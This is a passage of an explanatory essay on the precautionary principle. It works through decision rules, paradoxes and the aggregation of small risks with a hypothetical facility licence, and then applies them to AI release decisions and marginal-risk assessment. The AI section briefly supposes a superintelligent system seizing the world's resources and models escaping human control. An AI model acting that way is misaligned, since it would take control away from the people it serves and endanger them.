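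Manson also worries that Steel's approach would count the same harm two or three times. Scientists might evaluate a hazard cautiously, a government might tell its agencies to use precautionary rules, and an agency might then write an especially strict rule. If the experts' 5% credence in the alarming theory already errs on the side of safety, a regulator who applies a strict rule to it is more cautious than she may realise.

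### Maximin and minimax regret

Maximin, the rule that picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad, needs less information. The regulator only has to rank the outcomes.

| | If no accident would happen | If an accident would happen |
|---|---|---|
| Grant the licence | $20 billion gained, nobody dies | One million people die |
| Refuse the licence | Nothing gained, nobody dies | Nothing gained, nobody dies |

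She refuses because the worst outcome of granting is a million deaths, while the worst outcome of refusing is losing the income. The 5% chance that the experts give the alarming theory doesn't affect her decision, and she would also refuse if they gave it one chance in a billion.

That indifference to probability makes maximin implausible as a general rule. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares an option that yields 7 or 6 with one that yields 15 or 5. Maximin selects the first, because its worst outcome is 6 rather than 5, even if the second has a 99% chance of yielding 15.

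The philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore defends maximin only under four conditions, which he adapts from John Rawls:

- nobody knows the likelihoods, or the estimates are extremely insecure;
- the decision-maker cares little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees;
- the options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes;
- the threats are realistic.

Gardiner's everyday example is buying insurance. The facility is harder to classify. A million deaths are clearly unacceptable, and a theory that experts take seriously is probably realistic enough. Whether the likelihoods are too insecure to use depends on how much one trusts the 5% figure. The condition about gains is the hardest to meet, because it requires caring little about them, and few governments care little about $20 billion a year. The economist Jonathan Aldred reads this condition as saying that some outcomes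 are so bad that no gain can outweigh them. The facility then qualifies, but anyone who accepts that no gain can outweigh a million deaths has already accepted most of the case for refusing it.

Steel objects that Gardiner's conditions apply only to easy decisions. If a precaution is sure to prevent a catastrophe and costs almost nothing, many decision rules recommend it, including rules that conflict with maximin in other cases. Easy decisions therefore can't show which of those rules to follow when the precaution is expensive or might fail. Gardiner's version is coherent, but it covers few of the decisions that people argue about.

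*Minimax regret* gives some weight to the benefits lost by taking a precaution. The regret of a choice is the gap between its outcome and the best outcome that any option would have produced in the same circumstances. The rule is to choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest.

Hansson shows with an example how the two rules can conflict. A lake seems to be dying, and officials can add iron acetate, which would do some harm to the animals that drink the water. One group of scientists thinks the iron will save the lake, another thinks the lake will recover without it, and a third thinks the lake will die either way. Hansson values the death of the lake at −12 and the harm to the animals at −5.

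| | Iron saves the lake | Lake recovers anyway | Lake dies anyway | Worst outcome | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron | −5 | −5 | −17 | −17 | 5 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 | −12 | 7 |

Under maximin, the better choice is to do nothing, because the worst outcome is then −12 rather than −17. Under minimax regret, it is to add the iron, because the largest regret is then 5 rather than 7. Hansson takes precaution to mean avoiding the worst case, so he prefers maximin. The economists Anthony Chisholm and Harry Clarke prefer minimax regret because it also counts lost benefits. Both positions are reasonable, so a regulator who has promised to "follow the precautionary principle" at this lake could still choose either option.

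The rules agree in the facility case. If she refuses the licence and there would have been no accident, her regret is $20 billion. If she grants it and the accident happens, her regret is a million deaths minus the $20 billion. Granting has the larger regret if she values the deaths at more than $40 billion in total, or $40,000 each.

### Rules for catastrophe only

The philosopher Lauren Hartzell-Nichols proposes separate precautionary principles for separate kinds of threat, rather than a single principle. In 2004 she and Derek Turner argued that every formulation of the precautionary principle they examined was unclear and that the formulations had no common core. Her later proposals include a Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle, whose eight conditions cover what counts as a catastrophe, what people must know before they act, and what makes a precaution appropriate. In an accompanying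 procedure, decision-makers estimate how likely the harm is under different scenarios, list the available precautions, judge how well each would work, and name who is responsible for carrying them out.

Most versions of the principle never mention who must act, so naming someone responsible is a useful addition. Steel doubts, however, that having many precautionary principles is a stable position. If they share something that makes them all precautionary, then there is a general principle. If they don't, the phrase "the precautionary principle" in treaties refers to nothing in particular. This matters for reading treaties, but a regulator facing one possible catastrophe could use Hartzell-Nichols's version without settling whether a general principle exists.

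The risk analyst Nassim Nicholas Taleb and four co-authors set a narrower limit in *The Precautionary Principle* (2014). They reserve precaution for ruin, meaning irreversible harm that can spread through a whole system, up to human extinction, and leave other harms to ordinary risk management.

Their argument starts from gambling. Suppose a gambler stakes everything she owns, again and again, on a bet with a 90% chance of doubling her money. Each bet has an excellent expected value, but after 50 rounds she has only about one chance in 200 of having anything left, because a single loss ends the game. In general, if each round carries the same chance *p* of ruin, her chance of surviving *n* rounds is:

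*chance of survival = (1 − p)ⁿ*

The gambler's chance of avoiding ruin falls towards zero as she keeps playing, however small the risk *p* in each round, and the same arithmetic applies to many small risks taken together. Taleb and his co-authors conclude that no benefit can justify risking everything in this way, and that whoever proposes such a risk must show that it is safe. They apply the rule to genetically modified crops, which they think could spread harm through ecosystems everywhere. They mostly exempt nuclear power, because even a terrible reactor accident is local.

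Their rule would probably leave the hypothetical facility to risk management, since humanity would survive a million deaths. But the same accident would come close to ruining a country of 1.2 million people, so anyone applying the rule has to decide whether the ruin of a single country counts or only the ruin of humanity.

The argument is persuasive for risks that a society keeps taking at a constant level. It is weaker for a danger that people face once or reduce each decade, because the chance of surviving may then never fall far. The argument also depends on refusal being safe. If humanity faces ruin from another source and the technology would prevent it, refusing the technology also risks ruin.

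### Threats that are merely imaginable

A rule about catastrophe needs some way to exclude far-fetched scenarios. In 2002 Manson examined a "catastrophe principle" under which any possible catastrophe, however unlikely, requires a remedy. He compared it to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because even a small chance of heaven outweighs any earthly loss. The standard objection to Pascal is that one can imagine other gods who would punish that belief. Likewise, anyone can imagine a catastrophe that follows from the remedy. A critic could claim that refusing a licence will ruin the company's investors, that the resulting panic will bring down a government, and that the new government will start a nuclear war. The principle would then require the regulator both to grant the licence and to refuse it.

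Defenders reply that a threat must be scientifically plausible. David Resnik, a philosopher of science, suggests judging this by, among other things, how precise and simple the hypothesis is, whether it fits what scientists already know, and whether similar events have happened before. He separates plausibility from probability, so a plausible threat can be almost certain not to happen. The war story fails his tests because nothing supports its chain of events, while the alarming theory passes because some experts believe in the mechanism it describes. European judges apply a similar filter when they refuse to let regulators act on a "purely hypothetical" risk.

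This is a good answer to Manson, but it requires judgement, and people who want a technology stopped will tend to find more threats plausible than people who want it built. It also doesn't help the regulator when the dangers on both sides are plausible.

### When refusal is dangerous too

Suppose refusing the licence leaves a one in 10,000 chance each year of an epidemic that kills one million people, and the facility would prevent such an epidemic. A rule against any option that could plausibly kill a million people would then forbid both granting the licence and refusing it.

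Sunstein directed his paralysis objection at a strong precautionary principle, which requires regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. Regulations carry such risks too, so the principle forbids whatever the regulator does. He thinks people overlook this because they concentrate on one danger and forget the others. In *The precautionary principle and the theory of choice under uncertainty*, Quiggin (2004) gives the realistic example of a country that restricts nuclear power as a precaution and may then burn more coal, when the possible harms of both are poorly understood.

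Randall replies that Sunstein attacks a version almost nobody holds, because most formulations apply only to serious harm. He adds that the dangers of acting and of not acting are seldom equal. Both points are fair, but limiting the principle to catastrophes doesn't help with the facility, since each option now threatens one. Other rules avoid paralysis only to give odd advice:

| Rule | Facility alone | With the epidemic |
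|---|---|---|
| Forbid any option that could plausibly kill a million people | Refuse | Forbids both options |
| Maximin | Refuse | Grant |
| Minimax regret | Refuse | Grant |
| Gardiner's restricted maximin | Refuse, if the gain counts for little | Does not apply |

Maximin now favours granting the licence, because a million people die in either worst case and granting it at least gives the country some of the facility's income. Minimax regret now favours granting it too, because the largest regret from refusing is a million deaths plus $20 billion, while the largest from granting is a million deaths minus $20 billion. Neither rule accounts for the accident being about five times as likely as the epidemic. Gardiner's version no longer applies because refusal does not guarantee an acceptable minimum.

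Steel rejects several solutions. Requiring a fixed minimum of evidence fails whenever the evidence that the precaution itself would cause harm also meets that minimum. Another philosopher, Per Sandin, suggests that a precaution is always against a particular danger. A surgeon who prescribes antibiotics is guarding against infection, so on this view the principle should not count the resistant bacteria that the prescriptions may encourage. Steel answers that there is no good reason to ignore a plausible and significant harm, and that ignoring such harms is what Sunstein objects to. Others say that the duty not to cause harm is stronger than the duty to prevent it. But a government acts when it regulates, so any harm the regulation causes would fall under the stronger duty.

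Steel relies on the consistency test instead. The rule against any option that could plausibly kill a million people supports refusing the licence because of the accident, but also counts against refusing it because of the epidemic. The regulator therefore can't use that version to justify refusal. She has to make the knowledge condition more demanding until it no longer covers the epidemic. She could, for example, require a yearly chance above one in 5,000. The accident, with an average chance of about one in 2,000, meets that condition and the epidemic does not, so she can refuse the licence without contradicting herself.

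This answers the charge of incoherence, but it has drawbacks. The average of one in 2,000 depends on the experts' 5%, the kind of number that supporters of precaution hoped to avoid. If the experts lowered it to just under 1%, the accident would become less likely than the epidemic, and the same procedure would favour granting the licence. The regulator also chose her threshold after looking at both risks, so the company could accuse her of fitting the rule to the result. Finally, she has set aside a one-in-10,000 chance of a million deaths, though she would probably have acted on it if it had been the only threat.

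She might instead base the knowledge condition on the quality of the evidence, which can reverse the result. Suppose the epidemic figure comes from a long record of outbreaks, while the accident has never happened and its figure depends on a disputed theory. As the condition becomes stricter, it will exclude the accident before the epidemic. When it excludes only the accident, the principle supports granting the licence, although that means about 500 expected deaths a year instead of 100. Consistency and efficiency alone don't settle whether the condition should depend on probability or on quality of evidence.

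If both threats are equally likely and equally well supported, no version passes the test and the principle offers no guidance. That is better than contradictory guidance, but the regulator still has to decide. Her best hope is often another option, such as refusing the licence and spending heavily on vaccines. This is a good reason for the Wingspread requirement to examine every alternative.

### Peterson's theorem and the replies to it

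In 2006 Martin Peterson published a proof that the precautionary principle is incoherent as a rule for choosing between actions. Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, sets out the four conditions of its strongest form. In plain words they are:

- **Precaution.** If two actions could lead to equally bad fatal outcomes, prefer the one less likely to do so, provided that the chances are not negligible and differ by enough. ("Fatal" means bad enough to trigger the principle.)
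- **Trade-off.** If a mediocre non-fatal outcome becomes more likely at the expense of a better one, some reduction in the chance of a fatal outcome exactly makes up for it.
- **Dominance.** If one action turns out at least as well as another whatever happens, do not prefer the other.
- **Ordering.** The decision-maker can rank all the actions, and her preferences never run in a circle.

Peterson showed that nobody can satisfy the precautionary condition and the other three together. He thought the other three were reasonable, so he concluded that precaution should be rejected as a guide to choosing actions. He thought it might still guide what people believe about a danger.

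Boyer-Kassem accepts the theorem's logic but disputes its conditions. He notes that they assume a complete list of possible outcomes, whereas many supporters of the precautionary principle think precaution matters most when nobody has such a list. The theorem therefore does not apply to cases like chlorofluorocarbons, which companies began to use when nobody was considering damage to the ozone layer as a possible outcome.

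He also argues that Peterson's precaution condition states the idea poorly because it compares only the most likely fatal outcome of each action. His example is a repair team at a leaking nuclear plant. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one plan kills the team in a single scenario with a probability of 10%. Another plan kills them in any of eight scenarios with a probability of about 5% each, or 40% in all. Peterson's condition favors the second plan because 5% is less than 10%, but no supporter of precaution would agree.

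His most important reply concerns the trade-off condition, which Peterson introduced for this theorem and which is not standard in decision theory. People who accept the principle often do so because they think no ordinary benefit can make up for a catastrophe, but the trade-off condition assumes that ordinary benefits can make up for some chance of one. The conflict is therefore unsurprising, and someone who rejects all such trade-offs has no reason to accept the theorem's conclusion.

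Most supporters, however, accept some trade-offs, because otherwise the tiniest increase in danger would outweigh any benefit. Stefánsson (2018), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, proves a stronger result against them. He drops one of Peterson's conditions and weakens the trade-off condition, so that a benefit need only make up for some added risk, not match it exactly.

The precaution condition can make a regulator's preferences circular through a series of small steps. Suppose a company offers her enough money to make up for raising the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 10 in a million to 11 in a million. The difference is too small for the precaution condition to apply, so she accepts. The company makes a similar offer for 12, then 13, and so on up to 20, and she prefers each situation to the one before. But the chance has now doubled, and if that difference is large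 enough to matter, the precaution condition requires her to prefer the situation she started from. Boyer-Kassem's objection about the repair team does not solve this problem, because each option here has only one fatal outcome.

The regulator could ignore differences in risk and instead set a level below which any catastrophic risk is acceptable. Stefánsson shows that the regulator's preferences then need not be circular, but her judgements about separate products may conflict with her judgement about all of them together. None of this applies when she can't tell which outcomes are more likely than others.

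Supporters who want a complete rule can give up trade-offs altogether. Paul Bartha and Tyler DesRoches, later joined by Steel, have proposed a model that ranks options by their chance of catastrophe and considers everything else only to break ties. Stefánsson (2024), in *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle*, states the rule in a form that comes to this:

*Choose B over A if B has the lower probability of catastrophe, or if the probabilities are equal and B has the higher expected value in other respects.*

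A regulator who follows this rule refuses the licence even when refusal leaves the risk of an epidemic, because the chance of catastrophe is one in 10,000 if she refuses and one in 2,000 if she doesn't. She is not paralysed, and she needs to know only which option is more likely to end in catastrophe, not by how much. The experts' 5% could be wrong by a factor of four in either direction without changing her decision. Steel and Bartha's *Trade-offs and the precautionary principle* (2023) extends the model to dividing resources among several possible catastrophes. If a catastrophe is "terminal", so that nothing afterwards makes any difference, the aim is to minimise the chance that it happens. This resembles Taleb's rule about ruin, except that it also counts the ruin that refusal might allow.

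The drawback is that the rule is absolute. The regulator would have to refuse a facility worth $20 trillion a year if it raised the overall chance of catastrophe from one in 10,000 to one in 9,999. The decision also depends heavily on where the threshold for catastrophe is set. Stefánsson imagines a government early in the Covid-19 pandemic that considers it catastrophic if a certain number of patients need intensive care. Its experts agree that without a lockdown the number will be at most one below that, and the government decides the economic gain from avoiding a lockdown is worth the harm. Then the least reliable expert arrives late and predicts one more patient. Since he might be right, under the rule no economic gain can justify avoiding a lockdown.

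Stefánsson argues that making the boundary vague does not solve the problem, because the government's choices can then form a cycle or leave it with no permissible option. He grants for the sake of argument that some catastrophes, such as human extinction, may be all-or-nothing, which would make a sharp boundary sensible. Bartha and DesRoches defend the model mainly as an accurate description of how people reason about precaution in real cases, and add that it is practical when the probabilities are too vague for a full calculation. Stefánsson accepts that people who use the model may sometimes do better than those who attempt cost-benefit analysis.

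### Whether risk aversion makes the principle redundant

Some critics think a regulator needs none of these rules, because expected-utility theory already allows for caution. In that theory, she averages how good or bad the outcomes are to her (their utility) instead of their value in money. Quiggin explains that an extra dollar usually matters less to someone who already has many, so a risk-averse person prefers a sure sum to a gamble with the same average payoff. Similarly, a regulator can count a million deaths in one accident as worse than a million separate deaths.

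Suppose she values an expected death at $10 million. The facility's 500 expected deaths a year then cost $5 billion, less than the $20 billion benefit, so a plain sum of expected values favours the licence. If she counts deaths in a mass accident as more than four times as bad as separate deaths, she refuses it. Risk aversion can therefore lead her to the precautionary answer without a special principle.

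It can do so only if she has probabilities. If the experts' credence in the alarming theory were 1% instead of 5%, she would have to count the deaths as more than 20 times as bad to reach the same decision. The philosopher Greg Bognar proposes that when she has no credence she trusts, she should treat the possibilities as equally likely. He argues that this leads to the same choices as Gardiner's maximin wherever Gardiner's conditions hold, and also works where they don't. But the answer depends on how she lists the possibilities. She expects about 5,000 deaths a year if she gives each theory 50%, but 500,000 if she gives "accident" and "no accident" 50% each. This seems to fit what Hansson calls the "tuxedo fallacy", because it treats assumed probabilities as if they were known.

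Expected-utility theory also leaves open how averse to mass deaths the regulator should be. She can follow it perfectly without being averse at all. So even if the theory supplies all the mathematics she needs, the precautionary principle can still be a moral claim about how much extra weight she should give to a catastrophe.

Quiggin gives a different reason for keeping it. He compares a series of methods, each accounting for more than the last. The simplest is to plan for the most likely case, which for the facility means trusting the reassuring theory and expecting one death a year. Averaging the theories raises the figure to 500, and adding risk aversion makes the same deaths count for more. Quiggin's own rank-dependent theory gives extra weight to the probabilities of extreme outcomes. If the regulator treated the one-in-2,000 chance of an accident as one in 400, the expected loss would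 rise from $5 billion to $25 billion, and she would refuse the licence without any further risk aversion.

At each stage, the simpler method proves too optimistic. Quiggin infers that the broadest available model probably leaves something out too, that it will usually err on the optimistic side, and that the error will be larger for poorly understood activities. He calls this the incompleteness hypothesis. It supports precaution as a limit on how people use their models, not as a formula for choosing. He cites planners' long record of overestimating the returns on investment projects, which fits the hypothesis but mostly concerns ordinary projects, not catastrophes.

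Models of what happens after a refusal can also be incomplete. In the original example, refusing the licence looked perfectly safe only because the example left out the epidemic. Quiggin's hypothesis favours precaution when people understand the consequences of refusing better than those of going ahead. They often do with a new technology, because refusing it mostly means carrying on as before. That assumption is less reliable when carrying on has dangers that nobody has studied.

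## Deciding how much one decision covers

A regulator who has chosen a rule and a threshold must still decide what to apply them to. She can judge a single licence, all the licences she grants in a year, or a whole industry over its lifetime. The same rule can permit every licence when each is judged separately but forbid the industry when it is judged as a whole.

### Many small risks under one threshold

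A typical precautionary rule applies only when a possible harm is both serious enough and likely enough. In "Time for Caution" (2022), the philosopher Johanna Thoma points out that risks of that size typically accumulate over time, so the rule may never apply if each act is judged separately.

Suppose 100 companies each apply to build a facility where an accident would kill one million people. Each facility would have a one in 100,000 chance of an accident per year, independent of the others. The regulator refuses any facility whose yearly chance is above one in 10,000, so she approves all 100. But over 50 years, the facilities together have about a 5% chance of at least one accident.

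| What she counts as one decision | Chance of an accident | Most that her limit allows | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One licence for one year | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Grant |
| One licence for 50 years | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 200 | Grant |
| 100 licences for one year | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Refuse |
| 100 licences for 50 years | 1 in 20 | 1 in 200 | Refuse |

The number of years doesn't change the result, because her limit is yearly. If the limit were one in 10,000 for all time, even a single facility would use it up in ten years.

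The obvious solution is to apply the threshold to the whole series of decisions. Thoma agrees that a precautionary rule has to constrain decisions over time, which requires details that the usual wordings leave out. But she thinks a rule of this kind invites procrastination too, partly because real thresholds are vague. If the law forbids "a serious chance" of disaster, no single licence makes an acceptable total risk unacceptable, so the regulator can always grant one more and plan to stop later.

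The other reason is that people ignore risks they have already survived. Imagine a laboratory running a series of experiments, each with a one-off chance of disaster of one in 100,000, under a limit of one in 10,000 for the whole programme. After ten safe experiments, the laboratory has reached the limit. The director can fairly reply that those ten dangers are over and that the eleventh experiment is no riskier than the first, but if she reasons this way every time, she never stops. To obey the limit, she has to treat it as a plan she made before the first experiment and keep to it even when the next one looks harmless. Keeping to a limit is slightly easier for the regulator, because the facilities she has already licensed are still running and still dangerous.

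### Whether expected value avoids the problem

Ordinary risk management does better here because its answer doesn't depend on how the regulator groups the licences. If she values each expected death at $10 million, a facility's ten expected deaths a year cost $100 million, so she grants a licence worth $200 million a year. She also grants all 100 licences together, because they bring in $20 billion a year and cost $10 billion. Benefits and costs both grow in proportion to the number of licences.

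That makes the method consistent, but not necessarily cautious. She has still accepted a 5% chance that an accident will kill at least a million people within 50 years. Some ways of adding caution also bring back the grouping problem. For example, Quiggin's theory gives extra weight to extreme outcomes, so 100 separate assessments may not agree with a joint one.

Even the plain calculation fails if analysts round small risks to zero. Suppose they ignore any chance below one in 50,000, and each licence is worth only $50 million a year. Each facility appears to carry no risk, so the regulator approves all 100. The country gains $5 billion a year and takes on expected deaths that she would have valued at $10 billion without the rounding.

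Interactions between risks cause a similar error. Suppose a failure at one facility can cut the power to another, so each pair of facilities adds a one-in-a-million chance of an accident each year. A hundred facilities form 4,950 pairs, which together add a yearly risk of about one in 200, five times the risk from the facilities individually. An analyst who assesses each facility separately misses more than four-fifths of the total risk. She can correct this by including the risk from the pairs each new facility creates, but only if she knows about the other facilities and how they interact.

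### Small steps in AI

Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, applies Thoma's argument to AI in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*. Each decision to build or release a slightly more advanced system adds very little to the chance of human extinction. The system may also bring large benefits, for example in medicine, so a politician who considers that decision alone may conclude that the precautionary principle permits it or even requires it. If she considers all such decisions together, the principle probably recommends caution. Vredenburgh argues that the principle gives no reason to prefer either approach. The politician also can't look for a choice that the principle supports under both approaches, because they give opposite answers. How many decisions she considers together will then depend on culture and other outside influences,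 and the response to climate change makes Vredenburgh pessimistic about how far ahead politicians will look.

She is right that the usual wordings don't fix a scope, but a regulator can find reasons for one elsewhere. If the limit exists to protect people, it should cover the total danger those people face. The EPA reasoned much this way when it judged leaded petrol by people's total exposure to lead. This is a good argument against judging one licence at a time, but it doesn't establish how wide the scope should be. If the regulator also counts dams, chemical plants and air travel, the total danger may exceed the limit before the regulator has licensed anything.

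The examples so far add up the chances of the same kind of accident. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes how damage itself can accumulate, and contrasts two routes to existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential. A *decisive* risk is the possibility of one abrupt event, such as a superintelligent system taking over the world's resources to pursue its goal. An *accumulative* risk comes from many smaller disruptions that weaken economies and institutions until a shock they might once have survived causes a permanent collapse.

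Her illustration is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, convincing fakes have ruined public debate, and criminals can get into people's homes and networks through household devices. An AI-driven cyberattack then blacks out power grids on three continents. Markets crash, disinformation hampers the response, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

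This is a thought experiment, and Kasirzadeh gives no probability for it. One objection is that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites the Covid-19 pandemic. The pandemic shows how quickly a disruption can spread, but most economies recovered, so it is weak evidence that such damage would be permanent.

If Vredenburgh is right about the mechanism, a regulator can't give each AI system a fixed chance of disaster and add the chances up, because the danger from one disruption depends on what earlier ones have already weakened. The regulator may also get no useful warning. Vredenburgh compares this to the banks before the 2008 financial crisis, which held less and less cash in reserve. A bank that ran short could borrow from another, so nothing happened that would have prompted stricter rules until the whole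 system was fragile. An accident is therefore more likely to alert people to a decisive risk than to an accumulative one. Vredenburgh adds that decisive risks can also build up, since each more advanced system may slightly raise the chance of a single fatal event.

### Judging a product by the risk it adds

Many AI developers and researchers estimate only the risk a new product adds to what already exists, which they call marginal risk, instead of the total. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, explain that marginal risk is generally easier to measure than absolute risk, because catastrophes are rare and there is little evidence for estimating their probability. *MARIA* (2025), a framework for assessing AI systems, also recommends comparison because absolute thresholds are "rarely workable in practice".

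The method makes sense because refusing a product protects nobody if people can easily get the same thing elsewhere. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues applied it to AI models that anyone can download and run. They found little added risk from using such models to discover software flaws, partly because defenders can use AI too, but considerable added risk from fake sexual images of real people. They warned that their framework can't settle whether to release a model, because it doesn't weigh the added risk against the benefits.

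How risky a model's release looks depends on the baseline. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes tests that OpenAI ran before it released gpt-oss-120b, a downloadable model, in August 2025. One test covered the practical knowledge and troubleshooting skills that could help someone misuse biology. Downloadable models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, two Chinese companies, performed comparably, so by that comparison the release added little to what was already available. But the best models in the test scored within five percentage points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts, so the whole group looks much more worrying when experts are the baseline.

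If the baseline includes everything already on the market, it rises with each release. In the facility example, the hundredth licence adds one in 100,000 to the yearly chance of an accident, just as the first did, and a regulator who looks only at additions won't notice that the total reached her limit at the tenth. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) therefore says that companies or regulators must set a stable level of tolerable risk before they use marginal risk. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, treats higher marginal risk as one reason for a company's safety framework to cover a danger, but according to Williams and colleagues, it has also warned of "risk creep".

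A forum post titled *marginal risk is bs* points out that a company can make any increase in risk look acceptable by splitting it into smaller steps, without slowing down overall. Small increases also add up across companies. If ten companies each raise the total risk by 1% a month, it grows by about 10% a month and more than triples in a year.

One commenter on the post gave an example in which the added risks do not sum to the total. Three developers each have an 80% chance of building an AI system able to kill everyone, and the first such system has a 90% chance of doing so. These invented figures give an overall chance of disaster of about 89%. With only two developers it would be about 86%, so the third adds less than three percentage points. The same is true of each developer, given the other two. Their separate additions total less than nine of the 89 points, because most of the danger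 would remain if any one of them stopped.

Williams and colleagues describe a worker who develops cancer after working in five asbestos mines, when exposure at any two would have been enough to cause it. Each mine owner could argue that his own negligence made no difference, but courts in some places would hold all five liable. The argument is no better when AI developers use it collectively, although a single developer may be right that stopping alone would make no difference.

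Even that narrower claim is often doubtful. A criminal may not know that an equally dangerous model exists, may find it hard to switch to that model, or may do more harm by using both together. Harm from bad medical advice grows with the number of people who receive it. If each of two models has an independent 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one escapes is nearly 2%.

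### Baselines, series and budgets

One remedy is to measure risk against a fixed baseline. In *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, Chen and Alaga distinguish a baseline without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, from one that includes the most dangerous models already available. They found that developers are inconsistent about which baseline they use. Under the first baseline, which stays fixed, a company that improves its model in 20 small steps has to report the whole improvement at the twentieth step. But a fixed baseline doesn't account for the number of products. Compared with a country that has no facilities, each of the 100 facilities still adds a risk of only one in 100,000.

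European transport regulators use a safety baseline that can only become stricter. Under a French principle whose name means "globally at least as good", a new system must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art. This prevents an unsafe competitor from lowering the standard, but it too sets no limit on the number of systems.

Regulators could instead assess a series of products together, which would show how many there are and how they interact. Vredenburgh suggests learning from the stress tests that central banks use to see whether banks could withstand a sudden shock. Researchers would first have to develop comparable tests for social institutions under pressure from AI. The series may also be hard to define in advance, since nobody knows which models companies will build or how people will alter them. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends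 agreeing on what would trigger further evaluation, because later modifications can weaken a downloadable model's safeguards.

A risk budget limits the total risk of a whole programme, and each new activity uses up part of it. With a budget of one in 10,000 a year, the regulator could license ten of the facilities. If the companies made each facility ten times safer, she could license all 100, which gives them a reason to do so. If the facilities interacted in pairs as described above, she could license only seven of the original design. The budget is the only one of these remedies that directly limits the total, but it needs usable probabilities, and for a new technology those may be no more reliable than the experts' 5% credence in the alarming theory.

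There is also a case for setting the budget early. Guillouet and Martimort, in *Precaution, Information and Time Inconsistency on the Value of the Precautionary Principle*, model a decision-maker whose actions accumulate towards a tipping point that she may pass without knowing it. The plan she would like to commit to at the start differs from the one she will want to follow later. They show that it is best to restrict her activity at the start when she is unlikely to pass the tipping point early, because she would otherwise increase it too quickly. Such a restriction would help the laboratory director who keeps discounting past dangers, provided that she can't lift it herself. Legislatures can usually lift their own restrictions, as Congress did for the Tellico Dam.

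Whoever holds the budget must therefore be able to see all the activities that draw on it and refuse the next one. A company can do this only for its own products. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of changes to AI companies' safety policies, quotes a June 2026 policy in which xAI commits to judging "the overall systemic risk" as well as each separate risk, but xAI cannot control how much risk its competitors add. Kasirzadeh proposes a network of bodies that each monitor one sector and share what they find, with central oversight of the most advanced AI. Its members might notice accumulating damage, but they could enforce a budget only if one of them could stop further deployments.

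A national regulator could manage the risk budget for the 100 facilities if an accident would harm only her country. If an accident would harm other countries too, governments would have to agree on a total and divide it among themselves. If ten countries each allowed a one in 10,000 chance of an accident per year, the people exposed to all ten would again face a chance of about one in 1,000.

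## Putting a number on human lives

Once a regulator has settled which activities a decision covers, she has to decide how much the possible deaths count. She can give each expected death a price, which a large enough benefit will outweigh. Or she can set a tolerability limit, which caps how often an accident with a given death toll may be expected, whatever the benefits. She would license the hypothetical facility at the usual American price per death, but refuse the licence under a British limit extended to accidents that kill a million people.

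### Where the $10 million comes from

The price is the value of a statistical life. Suppose that 100,000 people each face a one-in-100,000 chance of dying from a pollutant, and that each would pay $100 to remove it. Removing it prevents one death on average, and the group as a whole would pay:

*100,000 × $100 = $10 million*

The same figure comes from dividing what one person would pay to avoid a risk by the size of that risk. *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, a report from the Washington research institute Resources for the Future, says that this is "emphatically not the value of a human life". The $10 million reflects what each person in the group would pay for a small improvement in her own safety, not what she would accept in exchange for her life.

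In "The Life You Save May Be Your Own" (1968), the economist Thomas Schelling distinguished between saving a particular person and slightly reducing many people's risk of death. He observed that people will send money for one sick child's operation but hardly notice if a cut in hospital funding will cause a few more deaths among strangers. He thought economists had little to say about the worth of the child, but could ask the people who might need the hospital how much they would pay for a slightly better chance of survival.

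H. Spencer Banzhaf traces the idea further back in "The Cold-War Origins of the Value of Statistical Life" (2014). Around 1950, analysts at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that advised the US Air Force, looked for the cheapest way to bomb the Soviet Union. Their calculation included the cost of aircraft but put no price on the crews, so it favoured a plan that would have killed many airmen. The Air Force objected. In the early 1960s Jack Carlson, an Air Force officer writing a thesis under Schelling, used the Air Force's spending on escape equipment to work out what it was already paying to save a pilot. Schelling's essay instead used the price that people put on their own safety.

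Economists now estimate the monetary value of a life mostly from wages and surveys. In a wage study, they compare many jobs and use statistics to separate the pay for danger from the pay for skill, hours and location. If two otherwise similar jobs differ by one death a year per 10,000 workers, and the more dangerous one pays $1,000 a year more, the implied value of a life is $10 million. The method assumes that workers know the danger and could have taken the safer job. Dangerous jobs are often dirty or remote as well, so some of the extra pay may be for those conditions. The people who take these jobs may also mind danger less than most.

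Surveys can cover hazards that no job involves, and people who don't work. But the answers are hypothetical, and respondents often offer only slightly more for a much larger reduction in risk. Someone who would pay $100 to avoid a one-in-100,000 risk of death and $150 to avoid a one-in-10,000 risk has implied that a life is worth $10 million in one answer and $1.5 million in the other.

The evidence is nonetheless extensive. Resources for the Future cites a review by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development that compared 277 studies from 49 countries, and argues that decades of use and expert review show that the remaining uncertainty is acceptable for public policy. That seems right for everyday hazards such as road accidents and dirty air. It is less reassuring for catastrophes, because a study of wages can't show what people would pay to prevent an accident that kills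 a whole city.

### A price and a ceiling for the same licence

If the regulator values each expected death at $10 million, the expected deaths cost $5 billion a year, well below the $20 billion benefit, so she grants the licence. She would refuse only if she expected more than 2,000 deaths a year, which would require her credence in the alarming theory to be about 20% instead of 5%.

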